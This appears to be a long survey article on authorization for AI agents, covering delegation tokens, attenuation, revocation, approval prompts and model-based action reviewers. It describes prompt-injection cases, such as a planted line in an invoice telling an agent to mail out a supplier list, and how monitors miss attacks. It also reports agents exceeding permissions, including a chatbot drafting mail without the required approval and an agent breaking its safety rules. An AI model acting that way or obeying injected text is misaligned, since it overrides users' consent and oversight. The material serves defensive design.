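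An agent needs a different mechanism to reach another company's systems. Suppose an outside provider runs the company's mail, and employees sign in to it through the company's login service. Under *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), the agent's host requests a signed grant from the login service, addressed to the mail provider's authorization server. The host then exchanges the grant at that server for an access token. The provider already trusts the login service to identify employees, but it still applies its own rules before issuing the token.

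Under this draft, the login service arranges the connection between two applications and can refuse it, so the employer controls which agents reach which outside services. With ordinary OAuth, the login service receives no notice of such connections. However, Dana no longer sees an approval page under the draft, so a careless company policy could let an agent connect to Dana's mail without Dana noticing. The draft builds on a more general method described in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026).

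These specifications are at different stages:

| Specification | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | The agent's name beside Dana's | Published standard |
| Rich authorization requests (RFC 9396) | A description of the operation | Published standard |
| Identity chaining | A general way to carry authority between trust domains | Approved, and in the queue for publication in August 2026 |
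| Transaction tokens | Fixed details of a task within one trust domain | Draft 11, of 30 July 2026. The working group has reached consensus and planned to submit it for approval in December |
| Identity assertion grant | Access to another company's service, arranged by the login service | Draft 04, of 21 May 2026, from the working group. Its expiry date was 22 November |

Internet drafts expire after six months unless someone updates them, so an expired draft has not necessarily been abandoned. The proposals by McGuinness and Raut are individual drafts, which anyone may submit.

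### Three tokens for one delegation

South and colleagues extend OAuth for agents, using three tokens. The first, the ID token that websites already use for signing in, identifies Dana. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. Dana signs the third, the delegation token, which contains the permitted scope, an expiry time and fingerprints of the other two tokens. It can also include an address where a service can check whether Dana has withdrawn the delegation.

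The payment service would first check that the tokens for Dana and the agent are valid, then check Dana's signature on the delegation token. Next, it would compare the fingerprints so that nobody could attach Dana's delegation to a different agent. Finally, it would check that the delegation has not expired or been withdrawn, and that its scope covers the payment.

The agent's token matters because it lets a service take the agent's limits into account. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's agent signs in to a patient portal with basic credentials, and the portal treats it as able to do whatever a doctor can. The record includes a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can only read text. It suggests a diagnosis anyway, with a standard warning that the doctor overlooks. If a token had listed this limit, the portal could have asked a person to watch the video.

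The paper presents a design but doesn't test it. Dana needs a signing key, and if the agent's host keeps that key, anyone who takes over the host can sign new delegations in Dana's name. The delegation token also needs a precise scope. South and colleagues recommend defining the scope by resources, such as particular files or databases, because software can enforce those limits reliably, whereas a task like "draft a financial report" is hard to write as a list of operations.

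### The overlap between Dana's permissions and the grant

Whatever form the tokens take, the core rule is that the agent may do only what both Dana's permissions and the grant allow. If *D*(*t*) is the set of things Dana may do at time *t*, and *G* is the set that the grant allows, then:

allowed(*t*) = *D*(*t*) ∩ *G*

| Request | May Dana do it? | Does the grant allow it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
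| Pay invoice 731, for $480 | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Pay invoice 713, for $9,200 | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Approve invoice 731 | No | Yes, by mistake | Refuse |
| Pay invoice 731 after Dana leaves the department | No | Yes | Refuse |

The last row is the hardest to enforce. A token issued at 10:00 can carry the grant, but it reflects Dana's permissions only as of 10:00. If Dana changes jobs at 10:30, the payment service can detect the change only by looking up Dana's current permissions.

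The rule applies to authority that the agent borrows from Dana. A company may also want the agent to do something Dana can't, such as check whether a budget has enough money left without showing Dana the whole budget. The company then has to give the agent some authority of its own, which the agent can mix up with the authority it borrows from Dana.

### The confused deputy

This problem arises with the compiler Norman Hardy described in 1988, which a user could trick into overwriting its billing records. Applying the overlap rule to everything would have protected the records, because the user could not write to them. But the compiler could then never have recorded a bill, because no user had permission to write to the records. It needed to use the user's authority for the output and its own for the billing records.

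*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, traces the problem to the separation between naming a resource and having permission to use it. The draft notes that delegation can recreate the problem. If an agent has permission to query many supplier files and takes the file name from an email, the sender chooses which file it opens. The proposed remedy is for the agent to issue itself a narrower delegation, for one file, and use only that delegation in the request. With an AI agent, the host program should probably choose the file, since the email might mislead the model.

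Customer-support bots are especially vulnerable, and the June 2026 case of Meta's support bot and Instagram accounts illustrates the general problem. A bot that helps people with their accounts needs some authority over every account, but each customer should be able to affect only one. The bot can't rely on the customer's word for which account that is, so a separate check has to establish it. The account service should then refuse the bot's requests for any other account during that conversation.

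### Why a chain of grants cannot exceed the first

An agent may need to pass on part of its authority. Suppose Dana's grant allows the agent one helper, which will find Northfield's address. The helper needs to read the Northfield file but not to make payments. Attenuation is the rule that authority may shrink but never grow when one principal passes it to another.

Wei and Xiong define it for their effect-based grants. A new grant *γ*′ is no broader than its parent *γ*, written *γ*′ ≤ *γ*, if all four of these hold:

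- *C*′ ⊆ *C*: it permits no effect that the parent does not permit.
- *O* ⊆ *O*′: it keeps every fact that the parent requires, such as a colleague's approval.
- *X* ⊆ *X*′: it keeps every restriction on which sources may settle details.
- *Δ*′ ⇒ *Δ*: whenever its limits on time, use and delegation are met, so are the parent's.

Dana issues the first grant, *γ*₀, in a chain *γ*₀, *γ*₁, …, *γ*ₙ. If each later grant is no broader than the one before, then by induction *γ*ₙ ≤ *γ*₀ for a chain of any length.

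**Base case.** *γ*₀ ≤ *γ*₀, because every set contains itself and every condition implies itself.

**Inductive step.** Suppose that *γ*ₖ ≤ *γ*₀. Since *γ*ₖ₊₁ ≤ *γ*ₖ, the permitted effects satisfy *C*ₖ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ₖ ⊆ *C*₀. In the same way, *O*₀ ⊆ *O*ₖ ⊆ *O*ₖ₊₁ and *X*₀ ⊆ *X*ₖ ⊆ *X*ₖ₊₁, while *Δ*ₖ₊₁ ⇒ *Δ*ₖ ⇒ *Δ*₀. So *γ*ₖ₊₁ ≤ *γ*₀, which completes the proof.

The proof holds even if agents misbehave, but it assumes that a trusted component checks every step and compares every request with the grant. It covers only one chain at a time, so two helpers that each have permission for one payment could pay twice unless they share a ledger.

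Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, drafts a web format for delegation chains. The receiving service checks every link and rejects the chain if any link grants broader authority than its parent or expires later. Checking only the last link would miss a helper that had widened its authority before passing it on.

Signatures alone do not catch an overly broad grant, because a signature proves who issued the grant and that nobody has altered it, but not that it is narrower than the grant it was based on. The experiment in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) used signed requests and evidence of authorization, which increased the message from 513 to 3,870 bytes and took about 5 milliseconds at the median. These protections allowed the system to reject altered requests, replayed requests and impersonated senders. But a helper that signs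 an overly broad grant in its own name does none of those things. To catch it, a program has to be able to determine that "read the Northfield file" is narrower than "read supplier files".

### Should an agent be able to delegate at all?

Bucci and colleagues argue that forbidding agents to delegate makes systems less secure. If a company bans Dana's agent from delegating as a precaution, the agent may share its credential with the helper, which gives the helper more authority than it needs. Or it may make requests on the helper's behalf, and the log will show only the agent. In both cases, the company can't tell which of them did what.

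The argument is strong for helpers that the agent would use anyway, since a narrow grant creates a record of them. It is weaker as an argument against all limits on delegation. If the host keeps credentials away from the model, the agent cannot easily share them, and a company may have good reason to keep a supplier's file away from another firm's agent. A limit on the length of the delegation chain also stops helpers from starting more helpers without end. Dana's company could allow delegation only to its own registered helpers.

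### Macaroons

A macaroon, a kind of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, lets its holder add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting anyone. The holder of an ordinary OAuth token has to go back to the authorization server to narrow what it permits.

It uses a keyed hash, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. Suppose the service that stores supplier files has a secret key *K*. It creates a token for Dana's task and adds three caveats:

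```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "task 881, for Dana")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation = read")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "file = Northfield")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 12:00")
```

HMAC is the keyed hash, and each code becomes the key for the next line. The agent receives the four texts and the final code, *s*3, but not *K* or the earlier codes. Before passing the token to the helper, the agent adds a caveat of its own:

```
s4 = HMAC(s3, "field = email address")
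```

The helper gets the five texts and *s*4. When the helper asks for the address, the file service starts from *K*, repeats the calculation and compares the result with *s*4. It then checks that the request meets every caveat. If the helper deletes the last caveat to read Northfield's bank details, it needs *s*3 to make the token valid, which it cannot derive from *s*4. If the helper changes noon to midnight, the result no longer matches *s*4.

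Attenuation follows from this design. A request has to satisfy every caveat, so if *P* is what the original token allowed and *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the requests that satisfy each caveat, the final token allows:

*P* ∩ *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ ⊆ *P*

The file service must refuse a macaroon if it does not understand one of the caveats, since ignoring a caveat would widen what the token allows. Anyone who copies a basic macaroon can use it. A service needs *K* to check a macaroon, but anyone with *K* can also create new ones, which is awkward between companies that don't trust each other. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures instead, so other companies can check a token without being able to create one.

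*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) builds agent delegation on Biscuit. In a test with several agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the checks added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. The system rejected all 600 attacks, including attempts to hand over authority more times than permitted. Each link in the delegation chain added 340 to 380 bytes. The paper compares AIP with no authentication and with simple signed tokens, but not with a full OAuth system.

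Wei and Xiong report similar results from cA2A, a system for agents that exchange tasks through the Agent2Agent protocol. Its developers, Poddar, Fulkerson and Siddique, ran attenuation checks over 5,400 generated delegation chains. The system also rejected attempts to reuse a link within a chain or splice together links from different chains. Checking took about 0.22 milliseconds per hop, so a chain of ten hops would take just over two milliseconds, far less than a language model typically needs to write a reply.

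These tests support the claim that software can verify narrowing with little overhead. They do not measure whether agents choose the right authority to pass on. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe CAPMAS, a system that selects a scope based on what the subtask means and then uses macaroons to enforce it. If CAPMAS selects the wrong file, the macaroon will still enforce that selection. Wei and Xiong think the missing piece is a shared vocabulary for what agents pass on. That seems right, since a service must understand the terms of two grants to tell whether one is narrower than the other.

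### One agent, several people

The accounts team might also add the agent to a chat channel, where Dana, an intern and the purchasing manager can all give it instructions and read its replies. OAuth is a poor fit for this arrangement because it was designed around one user's consent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* found in 2025 that no popular protocol supported agents shared by people with different permissions.

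Suppose Dana asks in the channel what Northfield charges for paper. Dana and the manager may read the Northfield file, but the intern may not. The company could choose among several rules:

| Permissions the agent uses | What happens |
|---|---|
| Everyone's, combined | The intern can ask for the price and get it |
| Those of whoever asked | Dana gets the price, and the intern reads it too |
| Only those that everyone shares | The agent refuses, although Dana could open the file |
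| The asker's for reading, everyone's for posting | The agent reads the file and answers Dana privately |

The last rule works best because reading the file and posting the answer are separate disclosures. If *R*(*m*) is what member *m* may read and *M* is everyone who can see the channel, the agent may post information from a file *f* only if:

*f* ∈ *R*(*m*) for every *m* in *M*

For payments, however, if Dana asks the agent to pay invoice 731, it doesn't matter that the intern lacks permission to pay, as long as Dana has it. Combining everyone's permissions would be particularly dangerous here, because the manager can approve invoices and Dana can pay them. An agent with both permissions could do both at one person's request, and the company would lose the protection of having two people involved.

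Channels also gain members, and a colleague who joins next week may be able to read old messages, so the agent has to consider future members as well as current ones. An agent with a memory has a similar problem, because in May it could tell the intern a price that it looked up for Dana in April. The system would have to store the restrictions on the price along with the price. Dana could still copy the private answer into the channel, but the company could hold Dana responsible for that decision.

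### When permitted reads add up to a forbidden disclosure

A person may have permission to read two pieces of information but not what they reveal together. Suppose a manager is allowed to see total salaries for any group of employees but not individual salaries. The manager's agent finds that a department of six earns $390,000 in total, and that the five people other than its head earn $300,000. Both reads were permitted, but the agent can subtract one total from the other to learn that the head earns $90,000, which the manager is not allowed to see.

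Tallam calls this aggregation inference and cites a 2026 demonstration by Li. Li's agents, which had web search, linked anonymised interviews to particular people by dividing the job into steps that each looked harmless. People can do this too, but agents routinely split a question into parts and combine the answers, so they may do it without anyone intending it.

Attenuation does not prevent this, because the original grant permits every read. Labels on data help in some cases. In Wei and Xiong's model, a result inherits the restrictions of everything that went into it, so an agent cannot remove the restrictions on a confidential file by summarising it. But labels do not help here, because the manager was allowed to see both salary totals, so their difference inherits no restriction that would hide it.

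To block the disclosure, the company needs a rule about the combination, such as refusing a second total that differs from an earlier one by a single person. The system then has to keep a record of earlier requests. An older model, the Chinese Wall, uses such a record to prevent conflicts of interest. A consultant who has read one bank's files, for example, may not read a competing bank's. With agents, the record has to cover the manager and every helper together, or two helpers could each request one of the totals. Even then, these rules block only the combinations that somebody thought of, and the manager may already know one of the numbers.

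### Revoking a chain

Suppose Dana's agent gives its helper a token, and the security team then revokes the agent's grant. The helper should lose its authority too, while Dana should be able to keep working. Bucci and colleagues treat the ability to revoke an agent's access without revoking the person's as part of what distinguishes a delegation from a shared login.

Token exchange does not guarantee this result. The helper's token is new, and cancelling the agent's token does not automatically cancel it. If both last an hour, the helper could work until 11:55. If the helper exchanged its token for another at 11:54, and each new token lasted an hour, the chain could continue indefinitely. Hassan's rule that no link may outlive its parent prevents this, so if the first grant ends at noon, everything below it ends by then. Tulshibagwale and colleagues are less strict with transaction tokens.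 They allow one to outlast the token that the first service exchanged for it, though usually by minutes at most.

Even with expiry, the helper can keep its access for up to an hour, in this case until noon. To stop it at 11:00, the file service has to check on each request whether anyone has revoked a link above the helper. The list of revoked links can stay short, because a link can be removed from it once it would have expired anyway. But if the service that holds the list goes down, the file service must either refuse legitimate requests or accept ones that depend on revoked links.

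When another company runs the file service, that company also has to learn about the revocation. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile is a standard that lets companies notify each other of events such as a revoked session. DeCock reports that the original standard left so many choices open that a working group wrote a stricter version to help products work together. Members of the OpenID Foundation were due to vote on the stricter version by 10 October 2026.

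A security problem can also spread from a helper to the agent that delegated to it. If the helper was hacked at 10:50, revoking its token doesn't remove the address it gave the agent, and the agent may be about to send the receipt there. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the maximum permissions a delegation allows from those an agent can use at the moment, and lets a security event at either end of a delegation affect the work that depends on it. The company could suspend the agent's permission to send mail until someone had checked the address, while still letting it read the invoice. To do this, the system must have recorded that the address came from the helper.

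## Who decides what an agent may do, and does asking the user work?

Somebody has to choose the limits in Dana's grant, such as $480, one message and noon. That could be the company that makes the agent, Dana's employer, Dana, or a language model that infers the limits from the request.

| Who sets the permission | What they know | What they might write for Dana's task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's maker | Which actions often go wrong | Ask before spending money or sending a file outside the company |
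| The employer | Its budget, its legal duties and who does which job | "ap-agent" may pay approved invoices up to $1,000 and may never change bank details |
| Dana | What the task is for | Pay invoice 731 and mail Northfield the receipt, this morning only |
| A model | The wording of the request and the available tools | Read the Northfield file, pay $480 on invoice 731 once, send one message to the address in the file |

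A maker's rule has to suit every customer. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would get in the way of a customer who books through a specialist travel service, but would be too loose for one who never wants to share a passport number. The employer knows more than the maker but can't foresee a particular payment such as invoice 731. Dana knows what the payment is for, but may not realise that the agent must read the supplier file to find an address.

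A model can quickly turn a user's description of what an agent may do into a formal permission. In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), for example, a user can write that an agent may see the calendar for July, then edit the resulting permission before it takes effect. The system can also infer permissions from a request or a plan. Users have to watch for overlapping permissions, because deleting one doesn't end the agent's access if another still allows it.

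A system can also combine the four. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines a ceiling for each role, a classifier that fits permissions to the task, and a ban on certain combinations of permissions. The ceiling limits the damage from both a model's mistake and a mistaken grant, so the harder choice is who decides on the permissions below it.

### What researchers have built

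Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 that allow different users to have different permissions. They classified each system by how users state a policy, how the system turns that policy into internal rules, and how it enforces those rules. Some systems use more than one approach.

| Stage | Approaches, with the number of systems |
|---|---|
| Stating the policy | Plain language (6), a fixed choice such as "always" or "never" (5), nothing from the user (5), labels for private and public data (3), structured rules (2), the user's own code (1) |
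| Deriving the rules | Use the user's policy as it stands (9), let a model predict the rules from the request or context (7), let a model translate the user's policy (4), translate it with ordinary code (2), no internal rules (1) |
| Enforcing them | Ordinary code (12), a model that judges compliance (3), checking code that a model writes for each request (3), the user (3), checking code that a model writes once (1), checks from the tool's supplier (1), nothing (1) |

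Twelve of these designs try to reduce the user's effort, eleven state their rules in a mathematically precise form, and twelve enforce their rules deterministically, without relying on a model's judgement. None does all three. *AC4A* comes close, but it doesn't fully define its formal rules, and it relies on checks from tool suppliers, who may use AI in them. PRUDENTIA has precise rules and deterministic enforcement but interrupts the user too often.

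Michael and Roesner think the combination is achievable because several systems already manage two of the three. That seems right for the engineering, but systems often save effort by letting a model guess what the user wants, and precise rules don't correct a wrong guess.

Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. If Dana noticed a mistake during a long run, most of the systems would offer no clear way to correct it. Two other systems learn new rules from the user's approvals but give the user no way to prevent or undo this. The survey also found only one system designed with people who misuse a shared agent in mind, as the intern in Dana's chat channel might.

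### Five commercial agents in mid-2026

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They granted each agent some access, gave it tasks and then tried to withdraw the access.

| Agent | What they observed |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | It asked about every action that needed permission, and users could not approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | It had no permission settings for its remote browser, and opened Gmail without asking |
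| Claude chatbot | It usually asked, but a model sometimes approved an action instead |
| Claude Cowork | It asked for access to a folder, and users could not withdraw that access from the session afterwards |
| Codex | It asked by default, and users could switch to review by a model, but only for all tools at once |

Users therefore faced either frequent prompts or automatic decisions they could barely see or control. The Claude chatbot both prompted users and decided automatically under the same setting. With email drafts set to "Needs approval", it created a draft without asking and logged that no approval was required. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and told Anthropic on 2 July. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would expect to make the decision.

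According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model began reviewing actions by default on 14 August in new sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, on individual and small-team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps, starting the following week. Users can choose another mode, and employers can set a different default for Claude Code or disable automatic review there.

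OpenAI offers similar options but recommends a different one. Its Chinese-language guide, *权限* ("Permissions"), advises users to start with approval prompts for most tasks. Users have to enable automatic review in the settings before they can select it.

### How well do people answer?

Approval prompts protect Dana only if Dana answers them well. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this for one kind of permission, sharing personal data. They recruited 205 US adults and excluded two for invalid responses. Participants trained an imaginary assistant by answering 20 permission questions on subjects such as travel, health and finance. They could share or withhold each piece of data, either just this time or always. Five questions included data that the task did not need, and every question came with a warning that some data might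 be unnecessary.

Participants shared too much far more often than too little. None made the appropriate choice every time, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of the data. They shared data a task didn't need about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was needed, and about 38% of the time even when they correctly judged that it wasn't. These figures depend on the researchers' list of what each tool needs, and no participant risked any real data.

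The answers varied by subject. Participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment data but only 22.2% of financial data. But each participant was fairly consistent within a subject, and participants often agreed with one another, so Wu and colleagues tried to predict their decisions.

The researchers gave a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, each participant's background, attitudes to privacy and earlier decisions, along with suggestions based on people who had answered similarly. The test covered 7,563 decisions by 181 participants.

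| Method | Accuracy | Share of decisions it could make |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict "share" | 69.3% | 100% |
| Predictor with no earlier decisions | 66.9% | 100% |
| Predictor with decisions from 1–4 earlier requests | 77.7% | 100% |
| Predictor with all earlier decisions | 85.1% | 100% |
| The same, but only when highly confident | 94.4% | 25.9% |

The baseline in the first row reflects how often participants chose to share, which was in 5,244 of the 7,563 cases. A predictor given none of a new user's past decisions did slightly worse than this. Given the full history, it did much better, but it would still have shared 15.2% of the data that people wanted to withhold, or about 350 items. At the strictest setting, the user would have to answer about three in four requests.

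The test also used only "always" and "never" answers, which made up less than half of the total. It left out cases in which people wanted to decide again next time, which may be the hardest to predict. A perfect predictor would also copy people's mistakes. If Dana tends to share too much, an assistant that has learned from Dana would too.

### Consent fatigue

Consent fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without thinking after seeing too many of them. NIST compares it to an attack on login systems, in which a criminal who has the victim's password keeps sending login requests until the victim approves one to make them stop. An agent can wear a user down in the same way without any attacker. If Dana's agent processed forty invoices a day and asked about four actions for each, Dana would see 160 prompts a day.

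Users of Anthropic's coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, and 97% according to its August post. A quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97% of commands are safe, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of them. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers did not know which behaviour the study was measuring.

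People refused the dangerous commands 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The reviewer blocked 800 that a person had approved, and people refused six that the reviewer had allowed. Both missed another 110. The rate at which people refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is strong evidence that prompts wear people down, but the testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database is at risk may read the prompts more carefully. Anthropic also sells the reviewer and published the result to explain why the reviewer was becoming the default.

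In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants' responses to permission prompts depended on the action's risk and scope, its fit with the task, and where the agent was running. Time pressure affected how closely they checked. The researchers conclude that a system should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

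### Do rules written in advance work better?

Dana could avoid most prompts by setting general rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary, and seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

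Participants in the first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Review by a model first | Own rules |
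|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules got the weakest protection. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who had to approve each action. The difference between the rule-writing and model-review groups was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

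The rules had little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. When the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Every private-information action in the simulated day was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them all without stopping any requested action, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it. They didn't know what would happen that day, though, and Yan acknowledges that more specific rules might have worked better. An "ask before spending" rule would not limit the agent's spending on a day when Dana approved every request.

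Combining a model with a person can still let unrequested actions through. In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Participants in all three groups nevertheless reported feeling in control.

People who saw every action did much better in this study than Anthropic's testers. They read 18 plain-language descriptions, more than a third of which should have been refused, while the testers had to find one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The studies differ in too many ways to show what caused the gap, but both results fit the view that people judge best when prompts are few, clear and often worth refusing.

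### Letting a model judge

Automatic review replaces most of the user's approvals with those of a second model. In the version Anthropic described in March, the agent can read files and edit within the project folder without review. The second model reviews riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward approval, or the results of the calls, which might contain injected instructions.

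A quick first check tends to block too much, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. The judge treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent must stop and ask a person.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which a separate agent reviews requests to go beyond a sandbox. OpenAI reports that agents in this mode stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and that the reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it reviews. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, calls the mode "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

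The case for a model judge is that it doesn't tire and can take the task into account. Dana's role allows paying both invoice 731 and invoice 713, but a judge given Dana's request could detect that 713 is the wrong one. It also rarely interrupts. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 ordinary actions, the judge wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, Dana's 160 actions a day would produce less than one false alarm on average.

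But the judge makes serious mistakes too, missing about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. A judge might similarly take "sort out Northfield" as permission to pay. Anthropic concedes that automatic review is not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

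Still, the realistic alternative to the judge may be a tired person. Dana's agent would take 40,000 actions in 250 working days. If one in a thousand is dangerous and the rates from the study with paid testers apply, Dana would approve about 35 of the 40 dangerous actions, and the judge would allow about four. That is a large improvement, but one of those four could still be a payment to a criminal.

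An attacker can also try to fool the judge. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic reports that the judge missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automatic review, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with OpenAI's reviewer. However, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with no permission checks, so the result is better evidence of those models' own resistance than of the judge's effectiveness.

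A model can also misjudge what a tool does. Yan built a classifier that reads a tool's name and description and decides which of the user's rules apply. It failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. When it ran again on ten tools chosen for their difficulty, it gave five of them different labels for the same action. The tool descriptions were ordinary, but a malicious supplier could write a misleading one.

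A model's decisions are also hard to inspect in advance. A person can read a rule that allows one payment of $480 and know what it permits. Reading a model judge's instructions and past decisions doesn't show for certain how it will treat the next payment. OpenAI's model reviewer gives a reason for each decision, but that reason may not reveal what caused the decision.

A company can avoid part of this problem by having a model write the permission rules and ordinary code enforce them. Five of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's survey work this way. The model may still write the wrong rule, but Dana can read it before any money moves. If the model sees only Dana's request when it writes the rule, a supplier's email can't influence the rule. But the agent may later need something the rule doesn't cover.

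### Comparing the designs

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compares six permission assistants that involve the user in different ways. It tests each in three scenarios with three synthetic responders, programs that stand in for users. These let researchers repeat the same test for every design and include behaviour such as permission fatigue.

The comparison found that user input can greatly improve privacy and security, and that AI help can reduce the effort of deciding, but no design was best in every setting. User input can help because only the user has some of the necessary facts. In one of the researchers' examples, somebody emails to ask for the details of a family reunion. A model may be unable to tell whether the sender is a relative, but the user probably knows at once.

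Synthetic responders can't show how attentive real people would be, though. Yan also cites the comparison's finding that a rule based on one decision may not suit a later case. For example, if Dana lets the agent mail a receipt to Northfield, the agent should not conclude that it may mail anything to Northfield.

### Approving a plan

Dana could also approve the whole task once, before it begins. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce consent fatigue. For invoice 731, the plan might be:

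1. Read invoice 731 and the Northfield file.
2. Pay $480 on invoice 731, once.
3. Send one message, with the receipt, to the address in the Northfield file.
4. Ask Dana before doing anything else.

With forty invoices a day, Dana would approve forty plans instead of 160 separate actions. Each plan would also show the payment and the message together, so Dana could notice if the receipt was about to go to the wrong company.

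People seem to examine plans more closely than permission prompts. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of prompts. However, they may reject a plan because they dislike the proposed solution, without considering its dangers. A fair test would be to hide a dangerous step in a plan, as Anthropic did with its prompts, and count how many people notice.

A plan can also be too vague or too exact. If the email with the receipt bounces, a plan that allows the agent to "resolve any delivery problems" could let it upload the receipt to an outside website. If the plan allows only the address in the file, the agent has to ask Dana again. Asking again is reasonable for an unusual event, but if the plan fails on every other invoice, the fatigue will return. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirmations at intermediate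 points to a single one at the end. For Dana, a sensible point would be just before the payment, which is harder to undo than reading a file.

Permission prompts could also offer more informative answers than "allow" and "deny". Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach. Dana might reject one address that the agent found online, or tell it to stop looking for addresses online. If Dana can only choose "deny", the agent might try the next search result in either case. Yan suggests that after several similar approvals, the system could propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm, such as always allowing receipts to Northfield's usual address. Confirmation matters because the user may have given the earlier approvals without thought.

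Dana's approval limits the agent only if the system turns the plan into a grant and refuses calls outside it. If the plan exists only in the chat, it is an instruction that the model can break, as the PocketOS agent broke its safety rules.

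## What stops an agent at the moment it acts?

A program that refuses calls outside Dana's plan could run in several places along the payment's path, each with different information about the request.

Suppose invoice 731 is genuine, but somebody has added a line telling the reader to mail the company's supplier list to an outside address. The agent reads the invoice, so Dana never notices the line.

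### Where a check can go

| Place | Information available there | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | The whole conversation | It cannot block a call |
| The host program, or runtime | Dana's request, every call with its inputs, and the source of each text the model has read | Actions that do not pass through the host |
| A tool gateway | Calls from many agents, with their inputs | Tools built into an agent, and usually the reason for a call |
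| An operating-system sandbox | Files, programs and network connections | The meaning of a permitted message or payment |
| The payment service | The credential, the amount and the invoice's status | What the agent has read, and what it does elsewhere |

The company can instruct the model never to follow orders in documents. But the model receives this instruction as text, just as it receives the invoice, and nothing checks its next call against the instruction. If the invoice influences the model more, the call goes out anyway. An instruction therefore makes a bad call less likely but cannot rule it out. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with injected text that was repeatedly rewritten to make it more effective. Against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 52% of the attacks succeeded. When the system also reminded the model of the user's request,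 40% succeeded.

The host is the first place a check can stop a call, because the host adds the credential to the call and sends it. It also has a record that Dana typed the request and that the invoice came from outside. Later checks lack this information unless the host passes it on. However, if the agent can write and run its own programs, one of them might contact the mail system directly, and the host would not detect it.

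A gateway sits between the company's agents and their tools, so the security team can write one rule for all of them. One such rule could block any message that sends the supplier list outside the company. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can run as a gateway, and notes that it then cannot protect tools built into the agent.

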